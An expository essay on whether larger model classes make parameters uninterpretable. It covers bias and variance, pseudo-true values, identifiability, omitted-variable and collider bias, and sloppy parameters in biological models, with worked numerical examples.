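# Does a larger model class make parameters uninterpretable? Bias, variance and the physical meaning of parameters

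## Model classes, bias, variance and the meaning of a parameter

A mathematical model turns inputs into predictions using parameters, which are numbers that the modeller sets by fitting the model to data. Some parameters stand for something that exists whether or not anyone builds the model. If a line relates the energy put into a machine to the work that comes out, the slope of the line is the machine's efficiency, which an engineer could check by other means. A single weight in a neural network (a model that connects many simple units, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function to the result) usually has no such counterpart. Statistics textbooks teach that there is a trade-off between flexibility and interpretability. How far that is true depends on what "interpretability" means, because the word covers several properties and a model can have some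 of them without the others.

### Model classes

A model class is the set of all functions that a model can represent as its parameters vary. For y = a + bx, the class is the set of straight lines. Adding a term cx² extends the class to include every parabola, and the class still contains every line because c can be zero. Two classes are nested when one contains the other, and the containing class is the larger one. Polynomials of increasing degree form a chain of nested classes.

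A small neural network fits the scheme less neatly. Suppose it has one input x and three units, each computing r(wx + u), where r leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The prediction is a constant plus a weighted sum of the three results. This network has ten parameters, and its graph is a connected line with at most three bends. Its class contains every straight line, since x = r(x) − r(−x), but no parabolas. Neither this class nor the quadratic class contains the other, even though the network has ten parameters and the quadratic has three. Counting parameters can also make a flexible class look small. The wave a·sin(bx) has only two parameters, but it can pass as close as one likes to almost any finite set of points if b can be made large enough.

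Nesting is a relation between sets of functions, so it does not guarantee that a parameter keeps its meaning in the larger class. For example, b is the slope everywhere in y = a + bx, but it is the slope only at x = 0 in y = a + bx + cx².

### Why a biased model can win

A larger model class can come closer to the truth, but it may also have drawbacks. Suppose that the outcome is y = f(x) + ε, where f is the true function and ε is noise with mean zero and variance σ². *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat, 1992) shows in a few lines that no predictor has a lower expected squared error than f, so we study how far a fitted model is from f.

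Fit the model to one dataset and call its prediction g(x). A different dataset would have given a different g(x). Let m(x) be the average of these predictions over all the datasets of the same size that one might have drawn. The error on a new observation then splits into three pieces:

y − g(x) = ε + [f(x) − m(x)] + [m(x) − g(x)]

Squaring this gives three squares and three cross-products, and the cross-products all average to zero. The new noise ε has mean zero and is independent of the training data, f(x) − m(x) is a fixed number, and m(x) − g(x) averages to zero because m(x) is by definition the mean of g(x). That leaves:

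expected squared error = σ² + [f(x) − m(x)]² + average of [g(x) − m(x)]²

The expected squared prediction error is the sum of the noise, the squared prediction bias and the variance. Prediction bias is the gap between the truth and the average fitted prediction. Variance measures how much the fitted prediction changes from one dataset to the next.

A model's accuracy depends on the sum of its squared bias and its variance, so a biased model can be more accurate than an unbiased one. For example, a rigid model with a bias of 0.3 and a variance of 0.01 has a squared error of 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10 on top of the noise, while a flexible model with no bias and a variance of 0.16 has an error of 0.16 on top of the same noise.

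The losing model can even be the true one. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, works through a regression in which two predictors really do drive the outcome, and compares the correct model with one that leaves a predictor out. In a general form that she takes from Wu, Harris and McAuley, the smaller and wrong model predicts better whenever

qσ² > β₂′X₂′(I − H₁)X₂β₂

Here q is the number of predictors left out, β₂ holds their true coefficients and X₂ their data. The matrix I − H₁ removes the part of X₂ that the remaining predictors can reproduce. The left side is the variance avoided by not estimating q coefficients, and the right side is the squared bias caused by the omission, both summed over the data points. Omitting predictors therefore reduces the total error when the data are noisy, the true coefficients of the missing predictors are small, the predictors are highly correlated,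 the sample is small, or the missing predictors barely vary.

As an invented example, suppose the noise variance is 1 and the omitted predictor has a true coefficient of 0.2, a variance of 1 and no correlation with the retained predictor. With 20 observations the right-hand side is 0.04 × 20 = 0.8, which is below 1, so the wrong model predicts better. With 100 observations it is 4, and the true model predicts better. But if the two predictors have a correlation of 0.9, only 19 per cent of the omitted predictor's variation is not shared with the retained one. The right-hand side then drops to 0.76, and the wrong model predicts better even with 100 observations. Better prediction is therefore poor evidence that a model is truer. Shmueli recommends treating explanatory power and predictive accuracy as separate dimensions, and points to Ptolemaic astronomy, which navigators went on using long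 after its explanation of the heavens had been discredited.

Geman and colleagues similarly argue that, on a fixed training set, a model with few parameters may beat a very flexible one even if the truth lies outside the small model's class. They concluded that nobody could teach a machine complex tasks without first building carefully chosen biases into it, because a method that assumes nothing needs prohibitively large training sets. But the bias-variance decomposition is only an identity and does not imply that variance must rise as the class grows. In very large networks, test error can start falling again as the network grows, a pattern known as double descent.

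### Prediction bias is not parameter bias

Everything so far concerns predictions. The bias of a parameter is the difference between its average estimate and the true value of the quantity it is named after. In the correlated case above, the wrong model, which omits one predictor, predicts better at 100 observations. But its coefficient for the predictor it keeps is too high by 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 on average, because that coefficient also includes part of the missing predictor's effect.

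*UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models* (O'Hagan, 2016) illustrates this with the machine from the opening paragraph. The model is y = βx, where β is the efficiency, with a true value of 0.65. Real machines lose some work to friction, so the real output in the example is 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x), a little below the line y = 0.65x. When the model is fitted to unlimited data with x between 0.1 and 4, the estimate of β settles at 0.565, which is 13 per cent too low. Yet at x = 3 the fitted line gives 1.695 and the real output is 1.696, so the model has almost no prediction bias there despite the error in β.

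Replacing the fitted slope with the true efficiency makes the predictions worse. At x = 4 the real output is 2.17. The line with the fitted slope predicts 2.26, and the line with the true slope predicts 2.60. The fit moves β away from its true value because doing so improves the predictions.

O'Hagan shows that a larger class need not cure both faults. If the modeller adds a completely free correction function to βx, the prediction bias within the range of the data can be made as small as one likes. But for any value of the efficiency β, some correction function makes up the difference exactly, so the data no longer favour any value of β over another.

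### Reference, identifiability, understanding

When someone complains that a model's parameters are uninterpretable, it is worth asking which of three complaints they are making.

One possible complaint is that the parameter does not refer to anything. O'Hagan distinguishes physical parameters, which stand for quantities with a true value outside the model that people often want to know for its own sake, from tuning parameters, which have no right value except the one that makes the model fit best. The distinction is less clear than it looks, because a physical parameter in a wrong model needs a definition that does not depend on the model. This is easy for the machine, since β is the rate at which effort becomes work when the effort is very small, and such a rate exists in reality. It is harder in O'Hagan's other example, where an object heats up in a hot medium and then cools as the medium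 cools. The model contains a cooling rate that assumes exponential decay, but the real cooling is not exponential, so strictly there is no such rate. He defines it as the slope of the logarithm of the curve at its point of inflection, which gives a "true" value of 0.413, though another definition could have been reasonable.

*Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) calls a model elementwise representational if every variable, relation and parameter in it represents something in the phenomenon. In its example, an imaginary researcher fits a line to predict Portuguese pupils' mathematics grades from their grades in Portuguese. The slope is 0.77 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.63 to 0.91). It describes how the two grades are associated among such pupils, but not how teaching Portuguese better would affect mathematics grades. She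 then fits a three-layer neural network to all the available information about the pupils, and the mean squared error on fresh data falls from 16.0 to 8.9. No weight in the network clearly corresponds to anything about pupils or schools, because a high value of one weight may raise or lower the predicted grade, depending on all the others. Some of the improvement in prediction probably comes from the extra information rather than the larger model class, since the line used only one input.

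A parameter can also refer to something real that the data cannot determine. A parameter is structurally identifiable if perfect, unlimited data would determine it uniquely. *On structural and practical identifiability* (Wieland, Hauber and colleagues, 2021) expresses this formally for a parameter pᵢ by requiring that whenever two parameter settings p and p′ give the same output, y(p) = y(p′), they also have pᵢ = p′ᵢ. *Think before you fit* (Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) gives simple examples of failure. In θ₁·exp(θ₂x + θ₃), θ₁ and θ₃ both scale the curve, so θ₁ = 2 with θ₃ = 0 produces the same curve as θ₁ = 1 with θ₃ = ln 2, and no experiment that measures only this curve can separate them. In exp(−θ₁t) + exp(−θ₂t), the data can determine the two rates but not which is θ₁ and which is θ₂, so each parameter is identifiable only locally, among values near its own.

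Practical identifiability concerns how well finite, noisy data determine a model's parameters. Wieland and colleagues call a model practically identifiable from its data if every parameter has a finite confidence interval. Preston and colleagues require an acceptably small uncertainty, which seems the better standard, since an interval from 1 to 1,000 is finite but useless for most purposes. To find the cause of non-identifiability, Wieland and colleagues recommend fixing the suspect parameter at a series of values and refitting all the others each time. If the best fit never changes, the parameter is structurally non-identifiable. If the fit worsens, but too slowly to rule out distant values on one side, the data are too weak, and more measurements of the same kind would help.

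Identifiability depends on the measurement scheme as well as the model, so it can change while the equations stay the same. *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* (2026) lists among the common mistakes applying the result from a textbook example to a model with a different measurement scheme. A lack of identifiability is not always a problem. In the model 1 + 1/θ, from Preston and colleagues, θ = 100 gives 1.01 and θ = 1,000 gives 1.001. Data will hardly distinguish these values, but that does not matter to someone who wants only the output. Preston and colleagues warn, however, that a parameter that makes no difference in the calibration experiment may make a large difference where the model is later used.

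An identifiable parameter can still be wrong. With unlimited data, the machine's fitted slope has no uncertainty, but it is 0.565 rather than the true value.

The remaining complaint is that nobody can follow what the model does. Lipton (2016) draws the standard distinctions in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for instance whether it provably converges to a unique solution. Lipton distinguishes these three kinds of transparency from post-hoc explanation, an account of the model's output that a separate method produces after training. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by these three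 kinds, and criticizes the literature for continuing to treat interpretability as a single property.

Lipton used these distinctions to argue against the idea that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. A linear model with thousands of coefficients is not simulatable. A linear model with heavily engineered inputs is not decomposable, while a deep network that works on raw data at least has meaningful inputs. Readers can also misinterpret a coefficient that seems easy to understand. In a linear model of flu risk, for example, the coefficient on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

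### The trade-off in its 2026 form

Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) argue in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* that the trade-off between expressiveness and interpretability is fundamental, because "an unknown or highly complex model is, by definition, uninterpretable". They call one model more expressive than another if it can approximate at least every function that the other can, which is effectively nesting. They rank deep networks as highly expressive and barely interpretable, decision trees and clustering methods as easier to interpret, and low-dimensional formulas such as Newton's law of gravity as the most interpretable and least flexible. They sensibly compare interpretability to the length of a model's shortest description, since it generally takes a longer description to single out one function from a larger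 set. They recommend using the most interpretable model that is just expressive enough for the job.

Gambhir and colleagues make this claim carefully. They define interpretability by a model's structure, and use "explainability" for the link between that structure and scientific knowledge. In some of their examples, a model has one without the other. The standard formulas for the density of dark matter halos (the clumps of invisible matter around galaxies) are easy to read, though nobody can explain why they have that shape. Simulations of quantum field theory on a lattice rest on first principles but are numerically very complex.

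Even so, their notion of interpretability depends partly on reference and identifiability. They hold that interpretability has nothing to do with domain knowledge, so that Newton's law would be just as interpretable with a different value of the gravitational constant. But they rank the law so high partly because the constant has a meaning, "the strength of gravity". That meaning is a matter of reference, since an inverse-square formula with a meaningless constant would be just as easy to calculate with. They also say that an interpretable model makes it easier to answer whether all its parameters are "equally informative". This is a question of identifiability, and a simple form does not settle it. For example, θ₁·exp(θ₂x + θ₃) is easy to calculate, but no amount of data on its curve will determine θ₁.

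Expressivity is a property of a class, whereas interpretability, as Gambhir and colleagues define it, is a property of one function with its parameters fixed. A more expressive class therefore doesn't by definition give a less interpretable model. A larger class contains every function of the smaller one, and a twentieth-degree polynomial is a line if its coefficients above first degree are all zero. Gambhir and colleagues accept that models can simplify at special parameter values, and that a penalty during fitting can push parameters towards zero. Whether the modeller ends up with a complicated function thus depends on the data and the fitting procedure. Also, if complexity made a model uninterpretable by definition, no experiment could be evidence against the trade-off between expressivity and interpretability.

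The case for a trade-off between the size of a model class and interpretability differs across the three complaints. Enlarging the class can plausibly make parameters unidentifiable. Wieland and colleagues describe how biologists start with a model that does not fit, add complexity until it does, and end up with parameters that the data cannot determine. But one of the two remedies they offer is to measure more, which restores identifiability without shrinking the class. Size itself does not seem to be why parameters fail to refer to anything in the world. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that scientists routinely extend a representational model term by term, keeping most of the old model intact and giving each new element a counterpart in the world, so the parameters still refer as the class grows. Nothing required the weights of their network to stand for anything. Size should matter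 most for human understanding, at least when that means simulating a whole model, but this limit applies to a linear model with ten thousand terms as much as to a network.

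## What one missing or added term does to a parameter

Adding or removing one term is the smallest change to a model class, and the algebra is short enough to follow in full. Leaving out a term can make a parameter estimate converge to a wrong value. Adding a term can correct this error, or it can reverse the parameter's sign while improving the predictions.

### Where the machine's slope settles

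The machine from the previous section turns effort x into work ζ(x) = 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x), while the engineer's model is y = βx, with a true efficiency β of 0.65. O'Hagan took the example from a paper he published with Brynjarsdóttir in 2014. Write E for the average over the efforts that the engineer tests. With unlimited data, least squares picks the β that minimizes the average squared gap E[(ζ(x) − βx)²]. Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives E[x(ζ(x) − βx)] = 0, and therefore

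β* = E[xζ(x)] / E[x²]

If the efforts are spread evenly from 0 to 4, the numerator is 3.018 and the denominator is 5.333, so β* = 0.566. O'Hagan starts the efforts at 0.1 and gives β* as 0.565.

Statisticians call β* the pseudo-true value. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) defines it as the parameter of the class member closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence, and calls it "the actual target of the fitting procedure under misspecification". The divergence measures how poorly one probability distribution approximates another. When the noise is normally distributed with constant variance, the closest member is the one with the smallest average squared gap, so the definition agrees with the formula above. Bayesian methods have the same problem. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* gives conditions under which the posterior distribution (the probabilities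 after taking the data into account) also concentrates around the closest member.

A modeller who can specify a plausible version of the truth can calculate the pseudo-true value, where the estimates will settle, before collecting any data. *Mind the second gap* (2026) does this for signals in data with gaps, using one optimization to find both that value and how widely the estimates will scatter around it.

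The machine's pseudo-true value, β* = 0.565, is an average of the efficiencies that the machine achieves at different efforts x, weighted by x². The efficiency at effort x is ζ(x)/x, which falls from 0.65 near zero to 0.54 at x = 4. Half of the weight falls on efforts above 3.2, where friction matters most. So β* is a fair summary of how the machine performed in this test, but it is not the quantity that the engineer named β.

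The same algebra works for any missing part. If reality is β₀x + d(x) and the model is βx, the fit settles at

β* = β₀ + E[x·d(x)] / E[x²]

The parameter therefore absorbs only as much of the missing part as a line through the origin can fit. If E[x·d(x)] is zero, the omission doesn't change β, however bad the predictions are. But a missing part that averages zero can still change β. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (Li and Xiong, 2022) fits θx to a system that follows 3x + sin(2πx) for x between 0 and 1. The sine wave averages zero over that range, yet the fitted θ is 2.52 rather than 3. The wave is positive in the lower half of the range and negative in the upper half, so a line with a lower slope captures part of it.

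Li and Xiong also use an example with a more familiar parameter, the acceleration due to gravity. A ball falls from eight metres with an initial downward speed of 1 metre per second, and they fit a model without air resistance to the ball's position over one second. The true value of the parameter in the example is 10, and the best fit is about 7.4. After one second the real ball is at a height of 3.5 metres. The fitted model predicts 3.3 metres, and the same model with the true gravity predicts 2.0.

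### More data and different ranges

O'Hagan fitted the line to simulated data of different sizes and over three ranges of effort. His estimates of β were as follows, with standard errors in brackets:

| Observations | Effort 0.1 to 2 | Effort 0.1 to 4 | Effort 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
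| Unlimited | 0.605 | 0.565 | 0.529 |

In the middle column, the estimate from 11 observations is already three standard errors from the true value of 0.65. With 91 observations it is between six and seven standard errors away, and in the right-hand column it is seventeen. More data makes the engineer more certain of the wrong value. The one estimate close to the true value, 0.656, is close by chance, since more data over the same range brings the estimate to 0.605.

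The estimates also depend on where the engineer measures. If a linear model is correct, the range of x affects only the precision of the slope. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) points out that if the model is wrong, the best-fitting line itself depends on how the inputs are distributed. *Models as Approximations I* (2014) concludes that two studies with the same variables and the same model may therefore estimate different parameter values. This can happen without a mistake in either study. An engineer who tests the machine gently will report an efficiency near 0.605, while a colleague who tests it harder will report 0.529.

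This can reveal a missing term, but it takes a fair amount of data. With 91 observations each, the two engineers' estimates differ by 0.083, almost four standard errors of the difference. With 11 observations each, they differ by 0.016 with a standard error of 0.067, and the engineers would probably conclude that they agree. A single dataset helps even less, because the fitted line for efforts up to 4 is never more than 0.1 from reality, while O'Hagan's standard errors imply noise of about 0.2 per observation. A narrow range also makes a wrong model look right, as *Models as Approximations I* notes, because a straight line approximates a short piece of a curve well. This is partly good news in the machine example, because at small efforts the line both describes the machine better and has a slope closer to 0.65.

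With two parameters, there may be no range of data that gives accurate estimates of both. In O'Hagan's heating and cooling example, the model θ₁t·exp(−θ₂t) has a true initial heating rate θ₁ of 10 and a cooling rate θ₂ that he defines as 0.413. He fitted it to 91 observations at a time. Early data, with t from 0.1 to 1, give a heating rate of 10.57 and a cooling rate of 0.159. Data with t from 0.4 to 4 give a cooling rate of 0.401, well within one standard error of the true value, but a heating rate of 12.77, more than fourteen standard errors too high. A modeller who checked this cooling rate against an independent measurement would find good agreement and might wrongly trust the heating rate from the same fit. The early data also extrapolate poorly, implying a peak temperature of 19.4 when the real peak is 12.2.

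### Adding the missing term

The obvious remedy for the machine is a larger class, such as y = βx + γx². Here β is the slope at x = 0, which is how O'Hagan defines the true efficiency, so the extension brings the parameter closer to its intended meaning. The new class still doesn't contain the true function, 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x), but with unlimited data spread evenly from 0 to 4, β converges to 0.642 and γ to −0.025. The bias in β falls from 0.085 to 0.008. With enough data, β can be separated from the correction because the x² term has a fixed shape, whereas a completely free correction function would leave β undetermined.

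The cost is variance. Over the range from 0 to 4, x and x² rise together, so the data have trouble separating a high β with a strongly negative γ from a lower β with γ near zero. Because both models pass through the origin, the relevant squared correlation is the one computed without subtracting means:

E[x³]² / (E[x²]·E[x⁴]) = 16² / (5.333 × 51.2) = 15/16

That leaves only one sixteenth of the variation in x for estimating β on its own. The variance of the estimate rises by a factor of 1/(1 − 15/16) = 16, and its standard error by a factor of 4. The range cancels out of the ratio, so these factors are the same whether efforts run from 0 to 2 or from 0 to 100.

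Whether the larger class gives a better estimate of β depends on the amount of data. The comparison below is a new, unpublished calculation from O'Hagan's standard errors. To get the quadratic's standard errors, it quadruples his for the range 0.1 to 4. It then combines bias and standard error into a typical error, √(bias² + standard error²).

| Observations | Line, effort 0.1 to 4 | Quadratic, effort 0.1 to 4 | Line, effort 0.1 to 2 |
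|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.090 | 0.116 | 0.077 |
| 31 | 0.087 | 0.068 | 0.059 |
| 91 | 0.086 | 0.049 | 0.050 |
| Unlimited | 0.085 | 0.008 | 0.045 |

With 11 observations over the wider range, the wrong small model estimates the efficiency better than the larger one. The two do about equally well somewhere between 20 and 30 observations, and with 91 the larger model is clearly better. The small model's typical error hardly falls as data accumulate, because nearly all of it is bias. These figures are approximate, because O'Hagan's standard errors are estimates from simulated data.

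The engineer can also keep the line but measure only up to x = 2, as the right-hand column shows. This does better than either alternative with 11 or 31 observations, and about as well as the quadratic with 91. It works because the line is nearly correct at small efforts. The engineer has to know enough about the machine to expect friction to matter less there, since 11 noisy points would not reveal it.

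The line typically estimates the efficiency with less error than the quadratic, but it understates that error. With 11 observations, its 95 per cent interval is about 0.51 to 0.62, which excludes the true value. The quadratic's interval would be about four times as wide and would usually include the true value. The line is therefore better for making a single estimate of the efficiency, but not for judging how well the data determine it.

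Continuing to add terms is also unwise. Adding a cubic term raises the variance of β to 100 times that of the line, again for efforts spread evenly from zero. With 91 observations, the standard error would be about 0.12, so the typical error would be larger than that of the original wrong model, even though the cubic has less bias.

### Omitted variables

The machine's missing term was a function of x itself. More often the missing term is a different variable, and the same reasoning then gives the standard formula for omitted-variable bias. Suppose that the truth is

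y = βx + γz + noise

and that the modeller leaves out z. Let k be the slope from regressing z on x, which measures how much z tends to change when x rises by one unit. Then the coefficient of x in the smaller model settles at

β + γk

The bias is zero if z has no effect on y (γ = 0) or if z is unrelated to x (k = 0). Otherwise the coefficient of x includes part of the effect of z. The formula applies to the machine with z = x². For efforts from 0 to 4, k is E[x³]/E[x²] = 3, so the pseudo-true slope of the line is 0.642 + 3 × (−0.0254) = 0.566.

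Luque-Fernandez, Schomaker and colleagues (2018), in *Paradoxical Collider Effect in the Analysis of Non-Communicable Disease Epidemiological Data*, simulate patients whose systolic blood pressure rises by 1.05 units for each gram of dietary sodium a day and by 2 for each year of age. Older patients also eat more sodium. For these settings k is about 1.29, so a regression that leaves out age should give a sodium coefficient of around 1.05 + 2 × 1.29 = 3.63. In a sample of 1,000 patients the coefficient was 3.96, with a standard error of 0.30. It fell to 1.04 when age was added.

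It is tempting to conclude that a modeller who cares about parameters should always include a variable that truly matters, and that only someone who cares about predictions should leave it out. Shmueli's inequality, which gives the conditions under which omitting true predictors improves prediction, seems to support this division. For a single omitted variable, however, the same condition decides both questions. Write γ̂ for the estimate of γ in the full model. The smaller model's estimate of β has a squared bias of k²γ², while the full model's estimate has an extra variance of k² times the variance of γ̂. So, assuming that the full model is true and k is not zero, the smaller model has the lower mean squared error for β whenever

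γ² < variance of γ̂

This is Shmueli's inequality with q = 1, rearranged. In the earlier example with two predictors correlated at 0.9 and 100 observations, the coefficient in the smaller, wrong model has a bias of 0.18, but its mean squared error is 0.18² + 0.01 = 0.042, compared with 0.053 for the full, true model. The smaller model predicts better and also comes closer to the true coefficient, because the full model cannot separate the two predictors with so little data.

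Explaining and predicting still call for different models, as Shmueli argues, but for other reasons. To explain, a researcher needs the coefficient to represent the causal effect in the theory under test and needs an honest account of its uncertainty, but prediction requires neither. In Shmueli's example, Lucking-Reiley and colleagues analysed 461 eBay coin auctions to find out what affects the final price. They kept statistically insignificant variables in their regressions to match their theory, though dropping such variables may improve predictions.

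They also left out the number of bidders because it results from the bidders' choices, although it probably affects the price. A low opening bid, for example, may attract more bidders. If a regression holds the number of bidders fixed, the coefficient on the opening bid no longer includes any effect that bid has on the price by attracting bidders. This is not a problem for forecasters who predict the final price while an auction is running, and Shmueli notes that the number of bidders so far is useful to them. An added variable can thus improve the predictions but change what the other coefficients mean, and more data does not resolve this conflict.

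### When an added variable does harm

Economists call a variable a "bad control" if adding it to a regression moves a coefficient away from the effect it should represent (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2019, *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control*). One important kind is the collider, a common effect of two other variables. Suppose that only rain and a sprinkler can wet a lawn, and that the sprinkler runs on a timer that ignores the weather. Whether it rains is then unrelated to whether the sprinkler runs. But if the lawn is wet and it has not rained, the sprinkler must have been on. On days when the lawn is wet, rain and sprinkler use are therefore negatively related, although neither affects the other.

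The simulated patients of Luque-Fernandez and colleagues have a collider too. Both sodium and high blood pressure raise the amount of protein in the urine:

pressure = 1.05 × sodium + 2 × age + e

protein = 2 × pressure + 2.8 × sodium + e′

Here e and e′ are independent noise terms with variance 1. When the researchers added urinary protein to the regression that already included sodium and age, the sodium coefficient went from 1.04 to −0.90. The fit improved greatly, as the Akaike information criterion fell from 2,808 to 1,303. This criterion measures fit with a penalty for extra parameters, and lower values are better.

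Both changes follow from the equations. Among patients of the same age and sodium intake, pressure varies only because of e, and protein varies by 2e + e′. The covariance of e with 2e + e′ is 2 and the variance of 2e + e′ is 5, so the best guess of e is 2/5 = 0.4 times protein's deviation from its mean among these patients. Including protein therefore reduces the unexplained variance of blood pressure from 1 to 0.2, and would reduce it just as much for new patients from the same population.

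But one more gram of sodium raises protein by 2 × 1.05 + 2.8 = 4.9. If two patients have the same age and protein level but one eats a gram more sodium, sodium accounts for more of that patient's protein, so e must on average be lower by 0.4 × 4.9 = 1.96. The sodium coefficient becomes 1.05 − 1.96 = −0.91. Luque-Fernandez and colleagues also got an average of −0.91 over 1,000 simulated datasets of 10,000 patients each. They put the bias at 13.3 per cent, but they got that figure by comparing 1.05 with 0.91, without the minus sign, and the estimate is off by 1.96, nearly twice the true effect.

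Unlike the line, which described the machine wrongly, the regression with protein correctly describes the average blood pressure of patients with a given age, sodium intake and protein level. The larger class also contains the function with a coefficient of 1.05 on sodium and zero on protein, but least squares does not select it because the function with −0.91 on sodium predicts better. The value −0.91 correctly describes how patients with equal protein levels compare, and it would mislead only someone who read it as the effect of eating more salt.

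The damage depends on how strongly the collider responds. Luque-Fernandez and colleagues also ran versions in which protein responds to sodium and to pressure with the same strength a. Repeating the calculation above for a true effect b gives a sodium coefficient of

(b − a²) / (1 + a²)

The estimate's sign flips once a² exceeds b. Their simulations follow this closely. For a true effect of 1, the estimate is 0.63 when a is 0.5, about 0.03 when a is 1, and −0.37 when a is 1.5. A moderate collider can make a real effect seem to vanish, which may be harder to notice than a reversed sign.

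Van Aalst, Ribeiro and Matuszyńska (2026), in *When Everyone Can Build a Model*, show the same danger in a model that combines regression with physiology. In their simulation, a drug lowers blood pressure. An observed variable, B, influences the dose and shares a hidden cause with blood pressure. Another observed variable, C, has two hidden causes, one of which also affects the dose and the other blood pressure. A regression on the dose alone omits B and therefore suggests that the drug raises blood pressure. Adding B recovers the true effect. Adding C as well, together with a variable that affects only the dose, makes the drug seem to raise blood pressure again. The researchers then use the regression results to set the resistance of the blood vessels in a standard model of arterial pressure. After a simulated increase in dose, the version with C predicts a rise in pressure instead of a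 fall.

The set of inputs with C fit the data best. That alone proves little, because adding inputs to a linear regression can never lower its fit on the data used to estimate it. But this set explained far more of the variance than the valid set, so a modeller who chose inputs by fit would have picked it. Fit improved both when adding B corrected the coefficient and when adding C made it wrong, so these improvements don't distinguish the helpful variable from the harmful one.

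How often this happens in practice is disputed. Ding and Miratrix (2014), in *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?*, worked out the bias for a collider like C, which responds only to hidden causes of the treatment and the outcome. They scaled all variables to a variance of 1 and assumed that the treatment has no effect. If the two hidden causes are independent, adding the collider to a linear regression produces a spurious effect of size

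|abcd| / (1 − (ab)²)

Here a and b link one hidden cause to the treatment and the collider, and c and d link the other to the collider and the outcome. Because four correlations multiply together, the result is usually tiny, at 0.0016 if all four are 0.2 and 0.0082 if all four are 0.3. With four equal links it can reach one third, but only if the hidden causes completely determine the collider. A reversal like the one van Aalst and colleagues simulated therefore needs unusually strong links or a weak true effect.

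Ding and Miratrix also found that leaving such a variable out is often worse than including it. If the hidden causes are correlated at 0.2 and the other links are also 0.2, including the collider reduces the bias by 29 per cent. They conclude that it is generally better to include a variable measured before treatment. This seems reasonable for variables like C, but it doesn't justify including variables like urinary protein, which respond directly to the treatment and the outcome.

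An experiment would distinguish the two cases. If researchers assigned the drug dose at random, neither B nor any hidden cause could influence it, and a regression on the dose alone would recover the drug's effect. Adding C would then do no harm and could make the estimate more precise. But if they assigned sodium intake at random and still added urinary protein to the regression, the coefficient would be as wrong as before.

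## Mechanistic models with many parameters

The regressions in the previous section went wrong because a term was missing or did not belong. Even when a model contains the right processes, with a parameter for each, the data may leave most of the parameters undetermined. This is common in models of cells and river catchments, which can have dozens of parameters but only a few measured outputs.

### Two decays in one curve

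Suppose a sample contains equal amounts of two decaying substances, and an instrument measures only the total:

y(t) = exp(−θ₁t) + exp(−θ₂t)

Perfect data would determine the values of the two rates but not which is which, just as the order of units in a neural network is arbitrary. Real data may not determine even the values. For example, the curve with rates 1.0 and 1.2 starts at 2 and stays within about 0.0045 of the curve with both rates at 1.1. Raising both rates from 1.1 to 1.2 moves the curve by up to 0.064, fourteen times as much.

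To see why, we can write the rates as m − d and m + d. For small d, the curve is approximately exp(−mt)·(2 + d²t²). A small change in the mean rate m changes the curve in proportion, but d affects it only through its square, which is 0.01 when d is 0.1. *Information geometry of multiparameter models* (Quinn, Abbott and colleagues, 2021) describes this geometrically. If the instrument takes readings at three times, each pair of rates gives a point in three-dimensional space, and these points form a surface. The surface folds over on itself where the rates are equal, and near the fold quite different pairs of rates give almost the same point.

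### The Fisher information matrix

The Fisher information matrix measures how strongly the predictions respond to each combination of parameters. For independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, its entries are

I_jk = (1/σ²) Σᵢ [∂y(tᵢ)/∂θ_j]·[∂y(tᵢ)/∂θ_k]

where the sum runs over the measurements. Each eigenvector of the matrix is a combination of parameters. If its eigenvalue is λ, the standard error of that combination is about 1/√λ, and the Cramér–Rao bound implies that no unbiased estimate can do better. Combinations with large eigenvalues are called stiff, and those with small ones sloppy.

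In an invented example, suppose 200 measurements are spread evenly from t = 0 to t = 10, with noise of 0.02 and true rates of 1.0 and 1.2. The eigenvalues are about 19,600, which corresponds roughly to the sum of the rates, and 113, which corresponds roughly to their difference. The mean rate has a standard error of 0.010, but the difference, which is 0.2, has a standard error of 0.13. Reducing the standard error of the difference to 0.02 would take about 40 times as many measurements.

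The same fit predicts the total at t = 2 well, at 0.226 with a standard error of 0.003. If the estimate of one rate is too high, the other is usually too low, and the two errors nearly cancel. With independent errors of the same size, the standard error would be 0.021, seven times as large. If a chemist removes the faster-decaying substance, the predicted amount remaining at t = 2 is 0.135 with a standard error of 0.015, or 11 per cent, because the error in one rate no longer offsets the error in the other. According to *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (Transtrum, Machta and colleagues, 2015), a model's predictions are tight if they depend on the same stiff combinations of parameters as the data.

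### Seventeen models of cells

In *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007) examined 17 published models of processes such as metabolism, signalling and daily rhythms. The models had from about ten to more than two hundred parameters. For each model, they calculated how small relative changes in the parameters would affect the time courses of all the molecules. In all but one model, the largest eigenvalue was more than a million times the smallest, so the worst-determined combination of parameters was over a thousand times less certain than the best. The eigenvalues were spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, with no gap between important and unimportant combinations. Most combinations mixed many parameters.

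They then calculated how uncertain the parameters would be with plentiful, idealized data, assuming 100 measurements per parameter, each with 10 per cent noise, from a system that the model describes perfectly. In most of the models, many parameters would still be uncertain by more than 100 per cent.

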